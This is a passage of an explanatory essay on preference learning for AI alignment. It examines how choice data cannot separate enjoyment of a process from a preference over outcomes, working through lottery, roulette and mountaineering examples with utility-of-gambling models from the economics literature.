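# Enjoyment of the process versus preference over outcomes in learning human values

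## What a learner infers from a choice, and what the choice may express

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their choices, comparisons and ratings. Economists have long used it to predict how people would respond to a change such as a new tax. AI developers use it because they often cannot write down what a system should aim at. Nobody has a formula for a good answer or a good route home, but people can pick the better of two answers, and drivers leave a record of the roads they took.

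*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of economic and machine-learning methods, describes a real case of the road example, in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Scenery differs from the other factors because it doesn't affect where or when a driver arrives and matters only during the drive.

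A person who takes a road, plays a game or places a bet may want the outcome or may enjoy the activity itself. The choice often looks the same either way, so a system learning from it can mistake one motive for the other and go on to offer the wrong things.

### From choices to scores

The usual tool is a reward model, a function that gives each option a score. Engineers adjust the function until its scores fit a body of recorded preferences, and then train an AI system to produce options that score highly. (They usually add a penalty for straying far from the system's earlier behaviour, because a system can otherwise exploit flaws in the scores. The penalty limits the damage from a wrong score but does nothing to correct it.)

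Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of preference data in which two chatbots answered a question about who the president of South Africa is. One replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. Only that preference goes into the fit, so the comparison looks the same whether the rater liked the name, the caution or the fuller reply.

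To get from such records to scores, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B). Equal scores give each option a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives it about 95 percent.

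Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose a woman regularly passes a counter that sells lottery tickets for 2 dollars, and buys one on three visits out of four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score difference of ln 3, about 1.10, so the model places the ticket 1.10 points above keeping the money. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note, so scores of 101.10 and 100 fit her behaviour as well as 1.10 and 0 do. This ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The problem is that the 1.10 is a total, and the formula doesn't separate the parts that add up to it.

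The logistic formula is a special case of a wider model of choice that AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. With two options and β = 1, the model reduces to the logistic formula.

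Both rest on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this assumption from economics into machine learning, including the recommender systems that rank posts and videos by how likely a user is to engage with them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, attribute this way of ranking to the same assumption, which they consider mistaken.

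### Four reasons to buy one ticket

A lottery ticket is a good test of the assumption because it is such a bad buy on money alone. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2021) examined the two big American multi-state games, Mega Millions and Powerball. In early 2020, a ticket for either cost $2 and returned 60 to 66 cents on average, with a jackpot chance of about 1 in 300 million. A buyer therefore lost roughly $1.40 per ticket on average.

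She may value a large prize out of proportion to its size. Both jackpots then started at 40 million dollars, enough to let her stop working, and nothing she could do with 2 dollars comes near that. This is outcome utility, the value a person places on how things end up, regardless of how they got there. But leaving the smaller prizes aside, a 1-in-300-million chance is worth 2 dollars to her only if she values the jackpot as much as 600 million ordinary dollars, fifteen times its face value. Someone who wanted to help her would look for a game with the same jackpot and better odds.

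Or she may enjoy the wait. For three days she has a ticket in her purse and a house by the sea in her head. This is process utility, the value a person places on an activity or procedure itself, regardless of the result. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, argued that economists should make much more room for it, since people care about how things come about as well as about what comes about. Le Menestrel (2001), in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, applied the idea to betting. Expected utility deals in consequences and a pleasure in gambling is not a consequence, so Le Menestrel kept the pleasure out of expected utility and modelled choice as a combination of the two. A helper who understood this buyer would leave the wait alone, and might suggest one ticket for next week's draw in place of three for tonight's. Handing her 66 cents instead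 of the ticket would match its average payout and take away the thing she paid for. ("Process supervision", which means grading an AI's reasoning steps, is a different matter.)

She may also have the odds wrong, in which case she needs the correct ones. If she believes the chance of winning the jackpot is 1 in 10 million, a 40-million-dollar prize makes each ticket seem worth 4 dollars. At the true odds, the jackpot adds about 13 cents to a ticket's expected value.

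Someone may also buy a lottery ticket because she cannot stop. Last week she resolved to buy no more, but when she reaches the counter she buys one anyway. She already knows the odds, so telling her again won't help. A spending limit might, or a route home that avoids the shop.

Economists would call the wrong odds and the broken resolution behavioural biases, meaning mistakes or lapses of self-control that lead people to make choices they would not stand by. The formula gives all four buyers the same 1.10.

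### Enjoyment is not the same thing as error

Since enjoyment and bias can both explain why someone takes a losing bet, it is easy to file them together. They belong apart. An endorsed preference is one that a person would stand by when informed and reflecting calmly, and plenty of process enjoyment passes that test. A woman who knows the odds and has 2 dollars to spare may regard three days of daydreaming as cheap entertainment, and nobody has found a mistake in her reasoning. Wanting an outcome is no guarantee of endorsement either, as the buyer with the wrong odds shows. The two distinctions cross:

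| | She would stand by it when informed and calm | She would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She buys for the outcome** | She knows the odds and wants a small chance at a prize that would change her life | She wants the prize, and buys only because she thinks the odds are thirty times better than they are |
| **She buys for the process** | She enjoys the days before the draw and thinks them worth 2 dollars | The thrill of buying draws her back to the counter after she has resolved to quit |

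*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) objects to revealed preference as a target for AI because people have preferences for things that harm them. It adds that behaviour is reliable evidence of preferences only for choices people actually face, and contrasts revealed preferences with those a person would hold if rational and informed. Recognising when people enjoy the process matters just as much. If a system treated every losing bet as a mistake, it would discourage a person who bets because she enjoys daydreaming about a win, even though she endorses that pleasure.

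Real buyers won't always fit in one cell. Someone might enjoy the wait partly because she overrates her chances. Hearing the true odds would then correct her belief but also spoil the daydream, and it is hard to predict whether she would thank the person who told her.

### Why watching her buy does not settle it

More varied observation resolves some of the ambiguity. Suppose one point of score is worth one dollar to her. The ticket's monetary value is then −1.40 and its total value is +1.10, so something else about it must be worth 2.50. This may be the pleasure of waiting, or it may come only at the draw, because she values prizes above their face value. Both accounts predict that she buys three times out of four.

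Now let the shop sell a ticket with the same price, prizes and odds that pays out on the spot. If the 2.50 came from waiting, the instant ticket is worth −1.40 to her and the formula predicts that she buys it about one time in five. If the 2.50 came from the prize, she still buys three times out of four. (A real scratch card has thrills of its own, so the test is cleaner on paper than in a shop.)

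This is a small case of a general result. Write r(s, a) for the reward from taking action a in situation s. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour in a single environment cannot separate r from any function of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the situation that comes next, E is the average over what that might be, δ is the weight the person gives to the future, and h is any function at all. In effect h shifts value from one moment to another, here from the wait to the draw. Change the environment and the two rewards can predict different behaviour. Rawat and Rust also report a proof, by Cao and colleagues, that two sufficiently different environments are enough to fix the rewards up to a constant.

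Such results assume that the person decides well, or at least errs in ways the researcher already understands. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the observed behaviour. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

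Even then, any reward function whatever fits, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. They single out three odd pairs that fit anyone. For a visit on which the woman buys a ticket, the pairs come out like this:

| What she wants | How she decides |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing. Every act and every result is worth zero to her | By a fixed routine that takes no account of wants, and that includes buying the ticket |
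| To do exactly what she does. Buying scores 1 and walking past scores 0 | Perfectly. She takes the act with the highest score |
| To avoid exactly what she does. Buying scores −1 and walking past scores 0 | Perfectly badly. She takes the act with the lowest score |

The sensible readings also fit. For instance, she may love the wait and have good judgement, or she may love money and misunderstand the odds. Her behaviour gives no reason to rank these readings above the three in the table.

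The pair in which buying is its own reward has the form of process utility. Rawat and Rust describe a version for people who don't always do the same thing, in which the reward for each act equals the logarithm of how often the person performs it. For the woman at the counter, that gives −0.29 for buying and −1.39 for walking past. The difference is again 1.10 and the fit is perfect, but the rewards only restate how often she buys. Any behaviour can be made to look like enjoyment in this way, so a claim that somebody values the process needs evidence beyond the choice it is supposed to explain, such as the fact that she turns down the instant ticket.

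An observer who prefers the simplest explanation still can't easily rule out the three odd pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce everything the woman does, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. Each odd pair is that program plus a line or two, such as "pick the highest score", so all three are close to the minimum length.

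A realistic account of a person's choices is longer than an unrealistic one, because it has to state how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number (in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers) shifts what people will pay. The account must also explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Favouring simplicity therefore favours unrealistic pairings of a reward function, which describes what she wants, with a planner, which describes how she acts on it. Simplicity also can't distinguish her wants from their opposites, because reversing the sign of the reward function and reversing the planner to match leaves her behaviour the same and hardly lengthens the program.

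Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are short, given a programming language in which those extra lines are short. They conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and support this by pointing out how much ideas of what counts as rational vary between cultures and even within one person. They also argue that the preference for simplicity would still fail if it counted a program's running time as well as its length. If they are right, an assistant with no further assumptions cannot rule out that its best efforts on her behalf will be at least half as bad, judged by what she really wants, as the worst mistake it could make.

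Their poker example is less abstract. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and takes his confident play as a sign that he has them. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might tell the motives apart, but would first have to solve another problem of interpretation, working out which parts of that reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

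### What extra assumptions would do

People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must be relying on premises beyond the behaviour they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as deciding sensibly. No amount of observation can supply them.

The logistic formula assumes that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This assumption works for a shopper who sometimes grabs the wrong tin, but not for someone who buys lottery tickets every week because she overestimates her chances. A learner using the formula would mistake her consistent error for a preference for tickets. A modeller can add known biases by hand, but Tan and colleagues point out that this may leave out an important one.

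Economists often fix the value of one option in advance. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, the researchers assumed that a reader who stops reading gets zero reward from then on, and measured the value of the next chapter against that. For the lottery, the equivalent assumption is that walking past the counter is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are far from harmless, since a wrong one can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. For example, a woman might play the same numbers every week and dread seeing them come up on the one occasion she has no ticket. Walking past then has a negative value for her, and a model that sets it to zero will count her relief at having a ticket as enjoyment.

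Beliefs raise the same problem. Many economic models assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which rules out misjudged odds before the analysis starts. One can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. A study of professional tennis assumed that servers want only to win the game, and used this to estimate what they believed about their own serves. That assumption seems reasonable for professionals. But if we applied the same method to the lottery and assumed that money was the only reward, we would wrongly conclude that people who buy tickets because they enjoy waiting for the draw misjudge their odds.

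Some methods exclude process utility entirely. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, recovers reward functions from sequences of actions. One of its better-known algorithms comes with a proof that the recovered reward carries over to new environments. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment happens by chance and that the reward depends only on the person's situation, not on their actions. Rawat and Rust remark that economic applications rarely meet these conditions. Gambling violates the first because its outcomes are random, and it also violates the second if the person enjoys placing the bet.

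Other researchers try to supply the missing premise with data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows, and learning from it how behaviour relates to reward. This is difficult with gamblers, because a betting task with fixed cash prizes has a known reward only if nobody enjoys the betting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different premise, that people always make decisions in the same way, and treats the person as still learning. That would suit a new player who doesn't yet know how waiting for the result feels or how often she loses.

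A learner can also ask her. Her answer is direct evidence of what she endorses, unlike her purchases, and could distinguish the daydreamer from the woman who wants to quit. But it still needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values, and an experiment in which some participants reversed their view of the rational choice after hearing an argument for the other side. A woman who calls her ticket harmless fun on Friday, before the draw, may call it a waste of money on Sunday, so the learner needs a rule for which answer to count.

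## The roulette player who bets on odd and even at once

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36. Someone who bets 5 dollars on odd wins 5 dollars if an odd number comes up and otherwise loses the stake. A bet on even works the same way, and zero counts as neither. If a man makes both bets on the same spin, he breaks even on every number from 1 to 36, because one bet wins what the other loses, and he loses both stakes on zero. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) reports that people in casinos sometimes bet like this, though it doesn't say how many.

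A player who stakes X on each side has a 1-in-37 chance of losing 2X and otherwise breaks even. His expected loss is 2X/37, or about 27 cents when X is 5 dollars. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may be after the jackpot, but this bet can never make a profit. As long as he would rather keep 10 dollars than lose it, the way he values money can't make the bet attractive.

The obvious guess is that he likes gambling. Economists use the term "utility of gambling" for the process utility, or disutility, of taking a risk as such. They have alluded to it for over a century, but Diecidue and colleagues found only three earlier papers that built a formal theory of preference around it. Diecidue and colleagues think there are so few because any such theory has to break a rule that most economists regard as basic to rational choice.

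### Why von Neumann and Morgenstern left it out

The standard theory of choice under risk comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they published a short list of axioms about preferences, and in the 1947 second edition of their book they added a proof that anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if he assigned each outcome a numerical utility and chose the gamble with the highest average utility. Under one of the axioms, a person who prefers outcome A to outcome B must also prefer getting A for certain to a gamble that gives him A with some probability and B otherwise. A person who prefers keeping his money to losing 2X must therefore refuse to bet on odd and even at once, because he would keep his money with probability 36/37 and lose 2X with probability 1/37.

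Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that their theory left out a taste for risk. They asked whether a person might get some utility from the mere act of taking a chance, which averaging would wipe out. They replied that their axioms had more or less defined utility as whatever averages correctly, and that at that level "concepts like a 'specific utility of gambling' cannot be formulated free of contradiction" (quoted in Royden, Suppes and Walsh, 1959, *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*). They thought the axiom that came closest to excluding such a utility was the one that treats a half chance of a half chance as the same thing as a quarter chance. A person who enjoys the draw itself might well prefer two draws to one. Elsewhere in the book, they suggested giving up that axiom to allow for such a person.

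Diecidue and colleagues look at a single spin, where there are no stages to enjoy, and speculate that the contradiction had to do with stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if replacing some of the other's outcomes with better ones produces the first, and the principle of stochastic dominance is never to choose the dominated gamble. Not betting dominates the roulette bet, because replacing "lose 2X" with "lose nothing" makes the bet the same as not betting.

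### Adding a term for the thrill

The natural repair is an extra term. A person then takes a gamble P over a sure outcome x when

expected utility of P + thrill(x, P) > utility of x

Diecidue and colleagues point out that if the thrill of gambling can take any value for any pair of options, some value will always fit the player's choice, even when his choices contradict each other. A reward for doing whatever one does has the same fault. The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1967 that the approach gave no testable predictions. A usable model has to restrict the values the thrill can take.

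In *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling*, Fishburn (1980) added a bonus for gambling itself only when a person compares a gamble with a sure thing. A person choosing between two gambles compares only their expected utilities. In the simplest version, every gamble gets the same bonus, so the bonus can affect whether a player gambles or goes home, but not which table he chooses.

In John Conlisk's 1993 model, as Diecidue and colleagues describe it, the bonus is positive and small, so it can decide whether someone takes a small bet but hardly matters for large ones. Suppose a man has 10,000 dollars, his utility is the logarithm of his wealth (a common way to model dislike of risk), and any bet gives him pleasure worth 1 dollar. He accepts a fair coin toss for 10 dollars, because the risk bothers him only as much as losing half a cent, but declines one for 1,000 dollars, because that risk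 bothers him as much as losing 50 dollars. The same man can therefore enjoy small bets and still insure his house.

The 2004 model gives sure outcomes and gambles separate scales. A sure outcome x scores v(x), and a gamble scores the expectation of u, so the gap between u and v at a given outcome measures the thrill (or, where v is higher, the unease). Fishburn's model is a special case. The scale changes abruptly as soon as there is any risk, whereas in most rival theories a person's special liking for certainty grows gradually as a gamble gets closer to certain. Diecidue and colleagues find the abrupt change psychologically plausible because even a slight risk sets off new emotions.

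For the roulette player they set v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1. Money counts at face value and any gamble adds 1. Not betting scores v(0) = 0, and the bet scores

(1/37)(−2X + 1) + (36/37)(0 + 1) = 1 − 2X/37

The bet's score is above zero for any stake under 18.50 dollars a side. He plays at 5 dollars a side, where the score is 0.73, but not at 20 dollars a side, where it is −0.08.

These numbers explain why he bets at all, but not why he places the second bet. Betting five dollars on odd alone has half the expected loss and earns the same bonus, so it scores 0.86. A strong enough dislike of swings in his money would explain betting on both sides. If the thrill depended on the odds, the second bet might be even harder to explain. *Utility of gambling II* develops a model that adds a term based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is, to a weighted utility. A bet on odd alone is nearly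 a coin toss and has almost 1 bit of entropy, while the double bet has about 0.18 bits because it comes out the same way 36 times in 37. Someone who liked that kind of uncertainty would therefore bet on one side.

### The dominance theorem

The roulette player's violation of dominance doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Diecidue and colleagues prove that in their model a person obeys stochastic dominance only if he has no utility of gambling. Their proof relies on very small probabilities.

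Start with any outcome x, say 100 dollars, and a better one y, say 150. Offer the person a gamble that pays y with a small probability p and x otherwise. It gives him the 100 dollars with some chance of more, so it dominates the sure 100 and he must prefer it:

p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x) > v(x)

This has to hold for every p above zero. As p approaches zero, the left side approaches u(x), so u(x) cannot be smaller than v(x).

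Now take a worse outcome z, say 50 dollars, and offer z with probability p and x otherwise. This time the sure 100 dominates the gamble:

v(x) > p·u(z) + (1 − p)·u(x)

Let p shrink again, and v(x) cannot be smaller than u(x). The two must be equal.

This argument works for every outcome that has something better and something worse. If there is a best outcome, only its second half applies, and v might exceed u there. But getting the best outcome for certain beats any gamble with a chance of something worse, whether one values it at u or v, so one can lower v to u without changing any predicted choice. The same reasoning applies to a worst outcome. With u and v equal everywhere, gambles and sure outcomes are valued on one scale, as in expected utility theory.

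A dislike of gambling causes the same problem in reverse. With u(x) = x − 1, a free 1-in-37 chance of winning 10 dollars has an expected utility of −0.73, so the person turns down a gift. Replacing expected utility with prospect theory or most of its other rivals doesn't help, because the proof still holds as long as a tiny probability has a tiny effect.

Whether the roulette player is irrational depends on which outcomes are counted. If a spin costs him 27 cents and gives him a dollar's worth of excitement, he has made a reasonable purchase, and he violates dominance only because dominance here compares amounts of money and leaves out the excitement. Diecidue and colleagues similarly expect people to violate dominance in this narrow sense when the extra term has a concrete reason behind it, such as the trouble of signing a contract for anything risky, but to follow dominance whenever they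 can see it if the term reflects only a crude rule of thumb.

### A dislike of gambling and the Allais paradox

A negative utility of gambling can explain the best-known failure of expected utility, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Diecidue and colleagues take a person with 10,000 dollars in the bank, for whom a sure gain of x scores v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000). The same gain inside a gamble scores 5 percent less, so u(x) = 0.95·v(x). He faces two choices:

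| | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First choice** | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing. Score 0.48 | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing. Score 0.59 |
| **Second choice** | $1 million for certain. Score 4.62 | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing. Score 4.49 |

He takes the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second. Many people in experiments do the same, which violates expected utility. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89 percent chance of nothing becomes an 89 percent chance of a million in both options, and a change common to both shouldn't affect which is better. But the change also makes the safer option certain, so in the 2004 model it scores 4.62 on the v scale. On the u scale it would score 4.38, and he would still take the risk.

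Conlisk's model can't produce this switch because its bonus for gambling is always positive. The 2004 model allows the bonus to be positive or negative, even for the same person. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that u may lie below v at small and moderate levels of wealth and above it at high levels, so that the same people insure what they have and also buy a chance to win a million.

Later evidence supports the idea that some people treat certainty as special. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found that expected utility predicted choices well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40 percent of subjects. A jump between two scales could produce that pattern. The other 60 percent showed no such failure, so a learner would be wrong to assume that everyone has this jump.

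### Giving up transitivity instead

Bleichrodt and Schmidt (2002), in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*, doubt that people often choose an option when they can plainly see that another dominates it. They cite a review of the experimental literature that found very few who do. Their model also has two scales, u and v. A person scores both options with u if both are risky, and with v if either is certain. Each comparison therefore uses a single scale, so he never picks a dominated option as long as the two scales rank outcomes in the same order.

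His preferences violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. In Bleichrodt and Schmidt's example, u(x) = x and v(x) = √x. Gamble P pays 100 or nothing with equal chances, gamble Q pays 81 or 9 with equal chances, and the third option pays 30 for certain. Between P and Q he uses u, and P's average of 50 beats Q's 45. Between Q and the sure 30 he uses v, and Q's average of 6 beats √30, which is about 5.5. Between the sure 30 and P he uses v again, and 5.5 beats P's average of 5. So he prefers P to Q, Q to the sure 30, and the sure 30 to P. Bleichrodt and Schmidt point to experiments in which people often show cyclic preferences of this kind. They also prove that if such cycles are ruled out while u and v still rank outcomes alike, the model reduces to expected utility.

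Their model can't explain why the man at the roulette table bets on odd and even at once. Not betting has a certain outcome, so he would score both options with v, and no v that rises with money would score the bet higher. How much this counts against the model depends on whether he realizes that he can only break even or lose, since he may not have thought about zero.

People miss dominance when spotting it takes some arithmetic. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (2025) describes a choice between two gambles. The first pays £12, £14 or £96 with probabilities of 5, 5 and 90 percent. The second pays £12, £90 or £96 with probabilities of 10, 5 and 85 percent. In a 2006 experiment, over 70 percent of participants preferred the second, although the first dominates it. This becomes clear when the second gamble's 10 percent chance of £12 is split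 into two equal parts and the first gamble's 90 percent chance of £96 is split into 5 and 85 percent. The first then pays £14 where the second pays £12, £96 where the second pays £90, and the same amount everywhere else. Both options are risky, so a bonus for gambling as such would apply equally to both and can't explain the preference. A person who makes a dominated choice may therefore have missed the arithmetic rather than have a taste for gambling.

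### An attempt to measure it in cents

Royden and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic attempt to measure the utility of gambling by experiment. They recruited eight sailors from the Moffett Field air base and eight Stanford undergraduates, and gave each $2 of credit and six sessions of small bets on a die. The die had nonsense syllables on its faces instead of numbers, so that nobody could have a favourite number. For each gamble, the subject chose which three faces went with one amount, and the remaining three went with the second amount.

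The researchers took the measurements in the middle two sessions. They offered each subject a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and varied the sure amount until he no longer consistently picked one or the other. For example, a gamble with equal chances of winning 40 cents and losing 12 is worth 14 cents on average. If a subject stopped choosing consistently when the sure amount was 17 cents, gambling was worth 3 cents to him. The researchers did this for 27 gambles per person and plotted the results on a contour map, with the gamble's average on the horizontal axis and the difference between its two amounts on the vertical axis.

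They then used the maps to predict choices in the other four sessions, assuming that each subject maximised expected money plus the utility of gambling. They compared these predictions with those of a model in which people maximise only expected money. They left out three students who always maximised expected money. The gambling model predicted significantly better than the money-only model for the eight sailors, but significantly worse for the five remaining students.

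The maps give little support to the idea that some people like gambling and others dislike it. Only two subjects, both students, valued it positively across the whole range, and nobody valued it negatively throughout. When the alternative was a sure loss, six sailors and three students put a high value on middling gambles that lost money on average. One sailor was indifferent between losing 2 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 4 cents or losing $5. By the experiment's measure, the gambling was worth $2.46 to him. But the researchers had promised that nobody would lose more than the $2 of credit, so he may not have taken the $5 loss seriously.

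A bigger difficulty is that the measure picks up more than thrill. Someone who feels nothing about risk but values each extra dollar a little less than the last will also settle for a sure amount below the gamble's average. The experiment would record this as a distaste for gambling. Royden and colleagues knew of this problem, and credit the economist Jacob Marschak with showing that anyone who maximises expected utility fits their hypothesis. When they used the sailors' choices to compare the gambling model with one that had a curved utility for money and no thrill, the results favoured the curved-utility model.

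The 2004 model suggests a cleaner procedure. A researcher first finds u from choices between gambles, where any thrill applies to both options, and then finds a gamble that the person likes exactly as much as a sure x. The gamble's expected u is v(x). Any gap between u(x) and v(x) can't come from the curve in the value of money, because u already includes it.

### Inferring the thrill from his bets

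The next example is constructed, and nobody recorded these bets. A learner watches the man at the roulette table. When the stake is 5 dollars a side he takes the double bet 90 percent of the time. The learner fits the logistic formula with a single unknown w, the weight he puts on a dollar. Not betting scores 0 and betting scores −0.27w, since the expected loss is 27 cents. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a score difference of ln 9, about 2.20, so

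−0.27w = 2.20, which gives w = −8.1

The fit is perfect, and the learner concludes that he dislikes money. A system that acted on this would harm him. It would expect him to prefer tables with higher stakes, where he would lose faster, and it would treat taking all his money as helping him. Watching another thousand spins at 5 dollars wouldn't help, because it would only make the learner more certain of the −8.1 estimate. The learner assumed from the start that he could care only about money, and under that assumption only a dislike of money can explain a losing bet.

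Now give the learner a second unknown, a constant k for playing, and let it see him at a second stake. At 50 dollars a side the expected loss is 2.70, and he bets 60 percent of the time. Odds of 3 to 2 correspond to a score difference of 0.41:

k − 0.27w = 2.20
k − 2.70w = 0.41

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2.43w = 1.79, so w = 0.74 and k = 2.4. Since w is positive, he prefers more money to less. Dividing k by w gives the value of playing in dollars, about 3.25 a bet. This is the 2004 model with a bonus of 3.25 in place of 1, and under it he prefers to bet at any stake up to about 60 dollars a side. His choices at the second stake also refute the first estimate, since a man with w = −8.1 would almost never pass up the 50-dollar bet, and he passes it up 40 percent of the time.

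The figure of 3.25 is less certain than the algebra suggests. If the learner saw 100 opportunities to bet at each stake, chance alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 35 cents. Two unknowns can fit two observations like these exactly, so testing the model requires a third. For example, at 100 dollars a side the expected loss is 5.41, and he should bet about 17 percent of the time if the model is right.

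Even if he did, the learner could be wrong about w. Suppose part of his excitement grows in proportion to the stake, as the expected loss does. The learner could then infer only the difference between the two, however many stakes it tried, and he would care about money more than w = 0.74 implies. An American wheel, which has 38 pockets including two zeros, could separate the two because it nearly doubles the expected loss without changing the stake. At 50 dollars a side, the expected loss rises from 2.70 to 5.26 dollars, and the estimates above predict that he bets about 19 percent of the time. If he bets less often, some of his excitement probably comes from the size of the stake.

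The learner still can't tell from this what k is. It covers everything about playing that stays the same when the stake changes. That could be excitement, or it could be an ordinary outcome, such as the free drink that the casino brings to anyone at the table. The man may also wrongly believe that every bet earns points on his loyalty card, or he may have meant to go home an hour ago and be unable to get himself out of the chair. Any of these could produce the same 90 and 60 percent. Forgetting about zero wouldn't be enough, because a man who thought the bet was free and got nothing else from it would be indifferent, and the formula would predict that he bets half the time. Offering him the drink at the bar would test whether he plays for the drink, and correcting him about the points would test whether he plays for those. Somebody would probably have to ask him to find out whether he wants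 to be in the chair.

### When a taste for gambling misleads a learner

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that decisions under uncertainty reveal more about a person's preferences than clear-cut ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has shown to be healthy. It is harder to decide whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, and the choice shows how someone weighs freedom against public health. But feelings about risk can also affect such decisions.

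Their running example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so the learner can infer c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating. If the doctor were always certain of the diagnosis, any value of c would fit the doctor's decisions.

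The method assumes that the loss depends only on the decision and on which decision was correct, and that the chooser maximises expected utility. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some poor choosers, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but that doctor still picks the best rule based on those two readings. They leave prospect theory and other departures from expected utility to later work.

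A utility of gambling of the 2004 kind causes no problem in the doctor's case. Treating may turn out to be right or wrong, and so may not treating. Because both options are risky, the doctor evaluates both on the u scale and behaves exactly as the method assumes.

The thrill of betting does mislead the learner when one option is safe. Suppose a man can bet 10 dollars at even money on events whose probabilities both he and the learner know. If he cared only about money, and valued every dollar equally, he would bet whenever his chance of winning was at least a half. If each bet also gives him a thrill worth 3.25 dollars, a win is worth 13.25 dollars to him and a loss costs him 6.75, so he bets whenever his chance is at least about 34 percent. With enough observations, the learner can estimate this threshold, c = 0.34, as precisely as it likes. His choices will look consistent with the method,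 because a constant thrill depends only on his decision to bet, which the method permits. But a learner that assumes c reflects only his feelings about money will conclude that losing 10 dollars bothers him only half as much as winning 10 pleases him.

The estimate doesn't hold in new settings either, although Laidlaw and Russell intend it partly for predicting behaviour there. When each bet is 100 dollars, the same man switches at 48 percent. Declining the bet on odd and even is never the wrong decision, so no value of c between 0 and 1 would lead an optimal chooser to take it. The method therefore can't account for a man who takes it 90 percent of the time.

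## The mountaineer who wants some danger

Some mountaineers enjoy the danger of a climb as well as the exercise and the view. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, described a climber who is "not at all bent on suicide" but prefers a 95 percent chance of survival to either an 80 percent or a 100 percent chance. The paper derived expected utility from four postulates of rational choice and classed the climber's behaviour as "not rational".

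If life and death are the only outcomes, expected utility can't produce his ranking. Let life score L and death score D. A route with survival probability p then scores

pL + (1 − p)D

This rises steadily with p if he prefers life and falls steadily if he prefers death. A man who wanted to die would take the 95 percent route over the safe one, but he would like the 80 percent route even better. The climber's favourite lies somewhere in the middle, where a straight line cannot peak.

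A fixed bonus for taking a risk, of the kind Diecidue and colleagues allow, would fit the mountaineer's preferences but violate stochastic dominance. Someone who wants to keep expected utility could instead try treating surviving a dangerous climb and surviving a safe one as different outcomes.

### Writing the danger into the outcome

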